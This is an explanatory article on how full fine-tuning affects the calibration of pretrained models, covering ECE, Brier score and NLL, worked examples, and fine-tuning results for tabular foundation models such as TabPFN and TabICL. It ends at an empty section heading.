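# Full fine-tuning and the calibration of pretrained models

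## What is calibration, and how is it measured?

Full fine-tuning adapts a pretrained machine-learning model to a new task by continuing its training on labelled examples of that task, with every parameter free to change. This often makes the model more accurate but may worsen its calibration, which is the agreement between the probabilities it gives and how often the events occur. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is below its accuracy.

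Calibration matters when people act on a model's confidence as well as its answer. Suppose a clinic sends a scan to a radiologist whenever a model is less than 90% confident in its reading. If the model is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the clinic will miss twice as many errors at that confidence level as it planned for, and the model's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

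### Pretraining and the ways of adapting a model

Pretraining is a first, usually long, training run on a large general dataset, such as web text for a language model, photographs for an image model, or artificially generated tables for some models of tabular data. The resulting parameters are useful for many tasks. The model can then be used for a particular task in several ways, which differ in how much of the model they change.

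In zero-shot use, a model makes predictions without any gradient updates, the small corrections to its parameters that make up training. The name is a little misleading for tabular models. TabPFN, a widely used one, still needs the labelled rows of a dataset as context. It processes them together with the rows to classify and makes its predictions in a single pass, without changing its parameters.

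Linear probing trains a new linear output layer on top of a frozen pretrained model. It takes less compute than other kinds of training, but as *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformer Encoders for Audio-Image-Symbolic Music Retrieval* (2026) points out, it cannot change the representation, which is the internal description of the input that the pretrained layers compute.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters and leaves the rest frozen. The best-known method, LoRA, replaces a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with

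$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin trainable matrices, the rank $r$ is their shared narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A 768-by-768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 8 the two thin matrices have 12,288 between them, about 2% as many.

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters. Some researchers call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but others use that name for partial updates, and some papers use it for both. For example, *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses SFT for training all parameters but also lists a LoRA variant under "supervised fine-tuning".

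### From logits to confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits leaves the answer unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87. Training can therefore change confidence a lot without changing any answers. For the same reason, temperature scaling can adjust confidence after training, by dividing all logits by one number, without changing the answers.

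### The reliability diagram and three metrics

Nobody can observe the true probability that a given prediction is right, so researchers group predictions of similar confidence and count how many were right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. The procedure divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, called bins, and computes the accuracy and average confidence in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may be based on only a few predictions.

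Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the number of predictions overall. Fifteen bins is the usual choice.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For the chosen answer alone it reads

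$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - a_i)^2,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the confidence and $a_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The multiclass version sums the squared difference over all classes. With two classes that gives exactly double the chosen-answer score; with more there is no fixed ratio, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if both papers use the same version.

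Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages minus the log of the probability given to the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(y_i).$$

It is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training. It punishes confident mistakes severely, without any upper limit.

The Brier score and NLL are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. If a model is right 78% of the time, replacing every one of its confidences with 0.78 brings ECE to zero but removes all information about which answers to trust.

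### A worked example

Take a model that makes 100 predictions before fine-tuning. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.90, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.60, and 24 are right. Accuracy matches confidence in both groups, so ECE is zero. After fine-tuning, 90 predictions have a confidence of 0.98, of which 80 are right, and 10 have a confidence of 0.70, of which 6 are right. The ECE is now

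$$0.9 \times |0.889 - 0.98| + 0.1 \times |0.60 - 0.70| \approx 0.092.$$

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 86% |
| Average confidence | 78% | 95.2% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.092 |
| Brier score, chosen answer | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| of which calibration | 0 | 0.008 |
| of which refinement | 0.150 | 0.113 |
| NLL, if the task has two classes | 0.464 | 0.477 |

By ECE the model got worse, and by the Brier score it got better. The reason is that the Brier score measures two things at once. Suppose a group of predictions shares the confidence $p$ and a fraction $q$ of them is right. The group's average squared error is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which a line of algebra turns into $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Weighting by group size gives the split that *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) uses:

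$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, q_k(1-q_k)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Correcting every confidence to match the observed frequency would leave the refinement part unchanged. The refinement part is small when the answers in each group are almost all right or almost all wrong. In the example, the calibration part after fine-tuning is $0.9 \times 0.0911^2 + 0.1 \times 0.10^2 \approx 0.008$, and the refinement part is $0.9 \times 0.889 \times 0.111 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \approx 0.113$. Fine-tuning reduced the refinement part by 0.037 and added only 0.008 to the calibration part, so the total fell.

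That improvement in refinement comes from the model making fewer mistakes, not from better knowledge of which answers are right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits refinement into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy $\bar y$ and equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, while resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around that average. In the example, fine-tuning raises accuracy, which lowers uncertainty from 0.172 to 0.120. But resolution also drops, from 0.022 to 0.008, so the model's confidence is now a poorer guide to which answers are wrong.

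NLL splits in the same way. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to strictly proper scores for any finite number of classes, and *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) sets out the split of NLL for the chosen answer. Here NLL gives the opposite result. Its refinement part falls from 0.464 to 0.381, but its calibration part rises from zero to 0.096, so the total gets slightly worse. Ten wrong answers at 0.98 confidence account for more than four fifths of that total.

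According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), calibration loss used to be called "validity" and then "reliability", and refinement loss used to be called "sharpness" and "resolution".

Real models show the same disagreement between metrics. In *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026), adapting an image model to a dataset of textures lowered NLL from 2.70 to 1.93 but raised ECE slightly, from 0.191 to 0.204. A calibration metric can also improve while the predictions get worse, which is a stronger reason not to rely on ECE alone. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a correction method that had scored best on a calibration metric. Averaged over seven networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.039 to 0.003 (both multiplied by 100), but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score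 itself more than doubled.

### What ECE misses, and why small test sets inflate it

ECE measures calibration only for the model's top answer. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a physician, for whom the second or third most likely disease may matter a great deal. In the paper's tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a standard correction cut ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but it cut the error computed separately for each class by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

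ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions with confidence 0.81, of which 45 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.89, of which 40 are right. It is underconfident by 0.09 in the first group and overconfident by 0.09 in the second. With ten bins, both groups fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the groups fall in different bins and ECE is 0.09. With unlimited data, binning can make the measured calibration error lower than the true value but never higher, as *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves.

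With limited data, adding bins increases a second error, which works in the opposite direction by inflating ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model has five predictions at 0.90 in a bin, the observed accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or lower, but never 90%, and the expected gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.118. With 100 predictions in the bin, the expected gap is still 0.024. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. More bins leave fewer predictions in each, which makes this error larger.

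The worked example's starting ECE of exactly zero is an idealisation. On 100 fresh test cases, again with 60 at one confidence level and 40 at the other, the same perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.043, close to half of the 0.092 that the example attributes to fine-tuning.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulation. They generated outcomes for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier, drew a million test sets of 200 predictions, and applied the usual 15 bins. The estimated calibration error was systematically well above zero. In other simulations, they found that the best number of bins grows with the test set, that bias is worst for the best-calibrated models, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions are less biased than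 bins of equal width. They also found that detecting a true error of 2% takes more than 10,000 test examples, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% are reliably detectable.

Several better estimators still have this problem. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) built two-class test problems with a known true calibration error. On test sets of roughly 900 to 10,000 predictions, most of the estimators that fit their correction to the test points themselves, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the draws. Their own estimator fits its correction on separate data and underestimates the error on average. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version of ECE with squared gaps, that the bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test examples.

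How much the choice of bins matters depends on the use. For GPT-5.2 on a general-knowledge benchmark, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. That is tolerable when the gap between two models is large. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) computed ECE for 117,702 image networks and found that it ranks them much as most other calibration metrics do. The number of bins matters more for models that are already close to calibrated. After temperature scaling, ECE in that study doubled at 100 bins and rose fivefold at 500.

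These measurement problems particularly affect fine-tuning on few labels, because a project with few labels for training usually has few for testing too. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, use 100 test examples per class, so their two-class tasks have 200 test predictions each, the same number as in the simulation by Roelofs and colleagues. They average over thousands of such tasks, which removes the random scatter but leaves the bias. In a study that compares calibration before and after fine-tuning, the bias probably makes harm harder to detect, because it tends to inflate the ECE of the better-calibrated model more, though the spread of confidences also matters. A difference of one or two points of ECE on a few hundred examples is very weak evidence of either harm or improvement.

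### Three comparisons that answer different questions

Even with a perfect metric, a claim that fine-tuning harms calibration needs the right comparison. Suppose a model has an ECE of 0.03 when used zero-shot, 0.05 after LoRA and 0.06 after full fine-tuning, while the same architecture trained from scratch on the same labels has an ECE of 0.12. Full fine-tuning worsened calibration relative to zero-shot use, and did so more than LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned model is still much better calibrated than the one trained from scratch.

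Showing that fine-tuning degraded calibration requires comparing the same model on the same task before and after fine-tuning. Tanna and colleagues do this for tabular models, which is one reason their measurements are a good starting point. The comparison is only possible if the pretrained model already produces probabilities for the task, and many don't. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, found pretrained language models well calibrated and fine-tuned ones overconfident. But they measured the pretrained models on guessing masked words and the fine-tuned ones on classification, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the parameters from the effect of changing the task.

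Comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA or linear probing shows which method produces the better-calibrated classifier, but not whether either method made the model's calibration worse. Full fine-tuning sometimes produces the better-calibrated model. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had an ECE of 0.018 after full fine-tuning and about 0.15 after LoRA, based on one random seed. The fully fine-tuned model was also much more confident, at 0.96 on average compared with 0.80 or less, so high confidence alone is not evidence of miscalibration.

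Comparing a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch tests the value of pretraining, but direct tests are scarce. Tao and colleagues come close. They include convolutional networks trained from scratch and 11 vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, but the two groups also differ in architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues credit Guo and colleagues with showing that "fine-tuned vision models are overconfident", but most of the networks in that 2017 study had no pretraining. The exceptions were two networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, one on 200 species of birds and one on 196 types of car, with ECEs of 9.2% and 4.3%. Guo and colleagues did not measure either network's calibration before fine-tuning, and hardly could have, because a network with an output layer for ImageNet's classes does not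 produce probabilities for 200 species of birds. In such cases, the closest available substitute for a measurement before fine-tuning is a linear probe on the frozen network. The probe's calibration depends partly on how the new output layer was trained, so a gap between the probe and the fully fine-tuned model is weaker evidence of harm than a gap between zero-shot use and full fine-tuning.

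## What did full fine-tuning do to the calibration of tabular models?

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, for example one row per patient and one column per test result. For decades the strongest predictors for such data have been ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost, which must be trained from scratch on each new table. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained once on a very large number of tables so that it can make predictions on a new table without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot use in-context prediction, because the model uses the new table's labelled rows only as context.

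The main comparison of tabular models before and after full fine-tuning covers six models. Calibration clearly worsened in four and barely changed in TabPFN. But accuracy also fell, by up to 31 percentage points, and there are signs that the training procedure was at fault.

### How the context produces a prediction

TabPFN's predictions depend on both its parameters and its context, so it can be adapted by fine-tuning the parameters or by choosing the context rows more carefully, as *TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) points out. *Prior-Fitted Networks Scale to Larger Datasets When Treated as Weak Learners* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the context. TabPFN initially gave the correct class of one row a probability of about 0.19. Adding ten copies of that row, with its label, to the context raised the probability to 0.42. Twenty copies raised it to 0.75, and a hundred raised it to 0.98.

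The mechanism behind this is attention. For each row to classify, the network scores its similarity to every labelled row and turns the scores into weights. In *On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models*, Rubachev, Kotelnikov and colleagues (2025) tested how far these weights explain the predictions of TabPFNv2, the second version of the model. They took the weights from its last attention layer and used them in a weighted vote among the labelled rows. On Adult, a census table used to predict income, this vote was right 85.6% of the time and the full model 85.9%. TabPFN therefore works much like a search for similar labelled rows.

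### Why TabPFN's probabilities should be calibrated

TabPFN's developers pretrained it on artificial tables. They drew a random rule $\phi$ for generating data, used it to generate a labelled table $D$ and one extra row $x$, and hid that row's label $y$. The network gave probabilities $q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$ for the hidden label, and training adjusted its parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\right].$$

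This is the NLL of held-out rows, averaged over tables, which Zhang and colleagues call the prior-data NLL. To see what it rewards, fix one table $D$ and one row $x$. Many different rules could have produced that table, and the correct probability of the hidden label averages over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is given $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi.$$

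Statisticians call this the Bayesian posterior prediction. Because NLL is a proper scoring rule, the expected loss for this table and row is lowest when the network's output equals that prediction.

For example, suppose each artificial table records the tosses of one coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After three heads in a row, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is 0.8, because a fair or slightly biased coin could also have produced three heads. A model fitted only to those three tosses would give heads a probability of 1.0.

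The argument guarantees calibration only on average over tables like the artificial ones, and only if training comes close to the minimum. Real tables may differ, but zero-shot TabPFN does well on them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which its ECE stayed better than XGBoost's even when the data shifted over time. Researchers also use it as an output layer for image, text and audio features. Full fine-tuning keeps the same loss but replaces millions of artificial tables with a single real one. The network can reduce its loss by memorising that table's labels, and the argument for calibration no longer applies.

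### The measurements

The main measurements come from the company Lexsi Labs. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) introduced TabTune, a software library for fine-tuning tabular foundation models, and used it to compare calibration before and after fine-tuning. The 2026 study by Tanna and colleagues focuses on when fine-tuning helps. The two papers give identical calibration figures for the models that appear in both, so they count as one measurement.

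The six models are TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT, Mitra, and the group's own OrionMSP and OrionBiX. The researchers averaged results over 155 tables from the TALENT collection, 63 from OpenML-CC18 and 27 from TabZilla. In the 2026 paper, full fine-tuning used AdamW, a standard training algorithm, for up to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), stopping early if further training no longer helped.

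| Model | ECE, TALENT | Accuracy, TALENT | ECE, TabZilla | Accuracy, TabZilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.028 → 0.029 | 85.1% → 84.6% | 0.043 → 0.047 | 87.5% → 84.3% |
| TabDPT | 0.031 → 0.055 | 84.1% → 82.0% | 0.044 → 0.071 | 88.1% → 83.4% |
| OrionMSP | 0.022 → 0.047 | 84.6% → 79.1% | 0.031 → 0.077 | 88.2% → 74.5% |
| OrionBiX | 0.032 → 0.075 | 83.5% → 77.0% | 0.039 → 0.158 | 87.3% → 64.8% |
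| TabICL | 0.022 → 0.077 | 84.7% → 76.7% | 0.037 → 0.153 | 87.3% → 56.7% |
| Mitra | 0.224 → 0.172 | 39.2% → 54.6% | 0.195 → 0.202 | 31.5% → 46.1% |

Each cell gives the zero-shot figure and then the figure after full fine-tuning. The pattern is the same on OpenML-CC18, where TabICL's ECE rose from 0.037 to 0.116 and TabPFN's from 0.0375 to 0.0381. Across the three collections, ECE rose in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, and both exceptions involve Mitra. TabPFN's increases are very small and have no error bars, so they are not evidence of harm.

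Mitra's improvement is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because something was probably wrong with the zero-shot model. It was right on only 39% of rows in TALENT, where a random forest reached 83%, yet *Mitra* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results for it. TabTune's default settings for Mitra specify a network with only two layers, so the library may not have been running the released pretrained model.

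### How much of the damage is miscalibration?

Accuracy fell in all 15 combinations that don't involve Mitra, and ECE rose most where accuracy fell most, with a correlation of 0.95 between the rise and the drop. So these averages don't show the familiar pattern of a model gaining accuracy while losing calibration. TabPFN's clearest gain in accuracy, from 91.3% to 93.5%, came on tables with more than 100 columns, but the papers don't report calibration by table width.

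Lost accuracy also accounts for most of the rise in the Brier score. TabICL's score on TabZilla went from 0.130 to 0.408. The papers don't split the score into calibration and refinement, but they report the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin. For a two-class table, the calibration part of the Brier score, summed over both classes, lies between $2 \times \text{ECE}^2$ and $2 \times \text{ECE} \times \text{MCE}$. After fine-tuning, TabICL had an average ECE of 0.153 and an average MCE of 0.328 on TabZilla, which puts the calibration part between about 0.05 and 0.10. The total rose by 0.28, so lost refinement accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise or more. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over 27 tables as if they described a single two-class table.

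Fine-tuning probably made TabICL drift towards guessing the most common class on many tables. On TabZilla, its weighted F1 score, which penalises a classifier for neglecting the smaller classes, was almost equal to its accuracy before fine-tuning and fell to 0.473 afterwards. A classifier that always guessed the largest class, and was right 56.7% of the time, would score 0.41. On nine further tables, including census income, credit and criminal recidivism data, TabICL's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 45.8%. Always guessing the more common class in a two-class task is right at least half the time, so some of these runs must have gone badly wrong.

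A model that loses accuracy can stay calibrated if its confidence falls to match. TabICL's ECE quadrupled on TabZilla, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew. But ECE, MCE and the Brier score do not measure the direction of that gap, and neither paper reports average confidence. The results therefore show miscalibration but do not establish overconfidence.

### Was the training procedure to blame?

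In the TabTune paper, Tanna and colleagues blame overfitting, arguing that full fine-tuning erases what TabICL and OrionBiX learned in pretraining, especially on small datasets. Their breakdown by table size doesn't fit this well. If the main problem were too few labels, accuracy should have dropped least on the largest tables, but it dropped most there. TabICL lost 16 points of accuracy on tables with fewer than 1,000 rows, 9 points on tables of 1,000 to 10,000 rows, and 21 points on larger ones. OrionMSP lost 1, 5 and 16 points.

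Another possible explanation is the library's default settings. For models such as TabICL, TabTune splits each training batch in half and uses one half as context for predicting the other. TabICL's default batch has 16 rows, so the model is fine-tuned to predict from eight labelled rows, although in normal use it receives the whole training table. If the table has ten classes, every context is missing at least two. The model can then lower its loss by relying less on the context and favouring common classes, which would fit the low F1 score.

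By default, the TabPFN library instead gives the model the whole training table at once and holds out 30% of the rows for prediction, so the context is nearly as large as in normal use. TabPFN also appears to receive far fewer updates. On a table of 10,000 rows, TabICL's batches of 16 give it 625 updates per epoch, or 3,125 over its default five epochs. TabPFN's defaults seem to imply one update per epoch, which would give it 25 in total.

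Tanna and colleagues credit TabPFN's stability to its Bayesian design. That may be part of the reason, but TabICL was also pretrained on synthetic tables, and the two models differ in training procedure as well as design. The library's defaults may not have produced the published figures, since they differ from the single recipe that the 2026 paper describes for all models. Fine-tuning TabICL with full-sized contexts and measuring its ECE again would help separate the effects of design and training procedure.

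### Episodic fine-tuning

Episodic fine-tuning, which the Lexsi papers call meta-learning, imitates in-context prediction during training. Each step draws a new support set of labelled rows from the training table to act as context, and a separate new query set of rows whose labels the model must predict. In the 2026 study, the support sets had between 48 and 512 rows.

Calibration was usually better after episodic fine-tuning than after ordinary full fine-tuning, with a lower ECE in 15 of the 18 combinations. TabICL's ECE on TALENT was 0.036 after episodic fine-tuning, compared with 0.077 after ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.022 zero-shot. TabPFN's ECE after episodic fine-tuning was slightly lower than its zero-shot value on all three collections. Without LoRA, episodic fine-tuning also trains every parameter, so the difference between 0.036 and 0.077 must come from how the training was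 done, including a default learning rate for TabICL that is a fifth of the one used in ordinary fine-tuning.

TabICL on TabZilla was the main exception. Its ECE there was 0.203 after episodic fine-tuning, compared with 0.153 after ordinary full fine-tuning, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% zero-shot to 69.6% after episodic fine-tuning. On the other two collections, episodic fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by at most 1.3 points. TabZilla contributes only 27 tables, so a few failed runs could account for much of the average, but the papers don't give results per table. TabDPT was the other exception, with a higher ECE after episodic than after ordinary fine-tuning on TALENT and OpenML-CC18.

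### The results for LoRA cannot be used

Both papers also report calibration after LoRA, but for all five models and all three collections, those results are identical to the results for the same methods without LoRA. The accuracies differ. After ordinary supervised training, TabICL's accuracy on TabZilla was 56.7% with all parameters trained and 79.2% with LoRA, yet the reported Brier score is 0.4078 for both. A copying mistake would explain this. Another possible explanation is that the library switches to full fine-tuning when it cannot attach LoRA to a model, if this happened only in the calibration runs.

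The repeated figures most likely belong to full fine-tuning. On TALENT, TabICL's Brier score of 0.235 is plausible for full fine-tuning, which reached 76.7% accuracy, but hard to reconcile with LoRA's 56.9%, given that Mitra scored 0.468 at 54.6%. The full fine-tuning figures can probably be kept, but the table does not support the conclusion of Tanna and colleagues (2026) that LoRA preserves calibration better. A revised version of the TabTune paper adds zero-shot results for TabPFN-2.5 and keeps the repeated rows. A later release of the library by Lexsi Labs still lists LoRA for TabPFN as experimental.

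### Fine-tuning with a more careful recipe

Rubachev and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFNv2 much more carefully. They tried ten learning rates for each table and chose among them on validation data. They computed the loss on 1,024 rows at a time, used all the remaining training rows as context, and stopped after 16 checks without improvement. Accuracy rose on seven of nine classification tables, by up to 1.2 points, and fell on two. On Adult it rose from 85.9% to 87.1%. When they computed the loss on only two rows at a time, accuracy did not improve on Adult and fell slightly below its zero-shot level on Churn, a table of customer departures. This is direct evidence that the training procedure matters, but it covers only accuracy and a single model.

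They also found that fine-tuning on Adult concentrated the attention weights on fewer labelled rows for at least 80% of test rows, and that log loss improved most on the rows where this effect was strongest. Such concentration could improve or worsen calibration. A model that spreads its attention evenly over 100 labelled rows, 70 of them positive, will predict about 0.7. If it attends to only the five most similar rows and all five are positive, it will predict close to 1. That prediction is better if those five rows are a better guide, and overconfident if they are not. Rubachev and colleagues report accuracy for classification, and neither accuracy nor log loss can distinguish the two cases.

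Early stopping protects calibration only if the metric it uses is sensitive to calibration. The fine-tuning tutorial in TabICL's documentation allows up to 60 epochs and stops when validation ROC AUC stops improving. ROC AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive row above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can become far too confident without its ROC AUC changing. The tutorial also records validation log loss, which would show the problem, but does not use it to decide when to stop.

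How much fine-tuning helps also depends on where the training labels come from. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN-2.5 on the choices of a whole population of consumers. This helped most for consumers with short purchase histories, for whom the context held little information and the prediction relied on what the parameters already encoded. When the table itself is small, fine-tuning has much less to learn from. *Towards Synthetic Data for Fine-tuning Tabular Foundation Models* identified overfitting as a significant risk on such tables, and reduced it on five of them by fine-tuning on artificial rows modelled on the real ones. *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also found fine-tuning on small tables very difficult, and got more stable results by adding artificial rows generated from a causal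 model of the data.

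## Why does training on few labels make a model overconfident?

A model can overfit in its confidence alone, becoming more certain while its test accuracy stays the same. The cause is the cross-entropy loss. A large model soon classifies a few hundred training examples perfectly, but its training loss is still above zero, and further training can lower it simply by enlarging the logits. This also raises the model's confidence on new cases, including the ones it gets wrong.

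### A worked example with two classes

With two classes, the loss on an example depends only on its margin $m$, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class:

$$\text{loss} = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Suppose a model classifies all of its training examples and 90% of its test examples correctly, with a margin of +2 wherever it is right and −2 wherever it is wrong. Its confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$ on every example. If further training triples all the logits, the margins become +6 and −6, but the model's answers stay the same.

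| | Margins of size 2 | Margins of size 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Test accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Training NLL | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Test NLL | 0.327 | 0.602 |
| of which calibration | 0.002 | 0.277 |
| of which refinement | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Test ECE | 0.019 | 0.098 |

Rescaling the logits lowers the loss on each correct test answer by 0.12 but raises the loss on each wrong one from 2.13 to 6.00. The entire increase in test NLL comes from its calibration component, because rescaling doesn't change how well the model separates the classes.

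For margins of any size $m$, the average test loss in this example is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,m.$$

The first term is the training loss, which shrinks as the margins grow. The second term is the error rate times the margin, which has no upper limit. Their sum, the test loss, is lowest at $m = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, where confidence is 0.9 and matches the test accuracy. At larger margins the test loss rises.

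The model makes no training errors, so the training loss has no term for errors and no finite margin minimizes it. If the model got 1% of its training examples wrong, the training loss would be lowest at a margin of $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, where its confidence would be 0.99. Adjusting the size of the logits to minimize the training loss therefore matches confidence to training accuracy, which is a poor guide to accuracy on new cases once the model has fitted its labels.

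Having few labels makes this worse because the model makes more test errors, so the second term grows faster. It also makes the training set easier to fit perfectly. A linear output layer on 768 features can fit 768 training examples with any labels, even random ones, as long as the feature vectors are linearly independent. Full fine-tuning has even more freedom because it can also change the features.

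### How fast the logits grow

When the margin $m$ is large, the slope of the loss is about $e^{-m}$, so each step of gradient descent increases the margin by an amount proportional to $e^{-m}$. The margin therefore grows like $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and the training loss shrinks like $1/t$.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers. Their theorem applies to any dataset that a linear boundary can separate without errors, and to any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. The weights after $t$ steps are

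$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the separating direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes and the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ grows far more slowly. The direction of the weights settles while their length increases forever. The answers depend only on the direction, and confidence depends on the length as well. If the settled direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss must eventually rise in step with $\log t$.

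Their experiment with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shows the same pattern. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the weight norm roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the margin grows logarithmically, so reaching a margin of 6 takes about 55 times as many steps as reaching 2 ($e^4 \approx 55$). Most fine-tuning uses Adam or AdamW, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. Their steps don't shrink as the gradients do, so the logits can probably grow faster, though AdamW's weight decay counteracts this growth.

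The theorem covers linear classifiers, so it applies well to linear probing. Under further conditions, it also covers a single layer trained inside a deep network. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Standard transformers don't meet this condition exactly, because their residual connections add terms that scale differently. The theory therefore makes logit growth likely in a fully fine-tuned transformer but doesn't prove it.

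### The calibration generalization gap

In the example, confidence moved towards the training accuracy. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found the same tendency in real networks and used it to limit how badly calibrated a model can be. They start from an inequality that always holds:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

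The last term is the calibration generalization gap. In their experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy had a training ECE close to zero throughout training, even while they still made many training errors. The gap was also never larger than the difference between test error and training error. Together, these findings imply that a network's test ECE is at most about as large as that difference.

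The clearest example is a vision transformer that learned to tell cars from trucks in artificially generated images. For roughly the first 1,000 batches, its test error was above 20%, but its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test data. Then its training error fell below its test error, and the model became overconfident. By the end of training, its training error and training ECE were near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error.

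An overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, and the two are equal when the model's confidence is 1 on every case. The worked example comes close to this limit, with an ECE of 0.098 and a test error of 0.10.

Carrell and colleagues say both findings usually hold but have exceptions, and the example shows where one may fail. With margins of size 2, the model classifies every training example correctly but with a confidence of only 0.881, so its training ECE is 0.119. The limit is informative only once training has raised the model's confidence to its training accuracy.

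### What carries over to pretrained models

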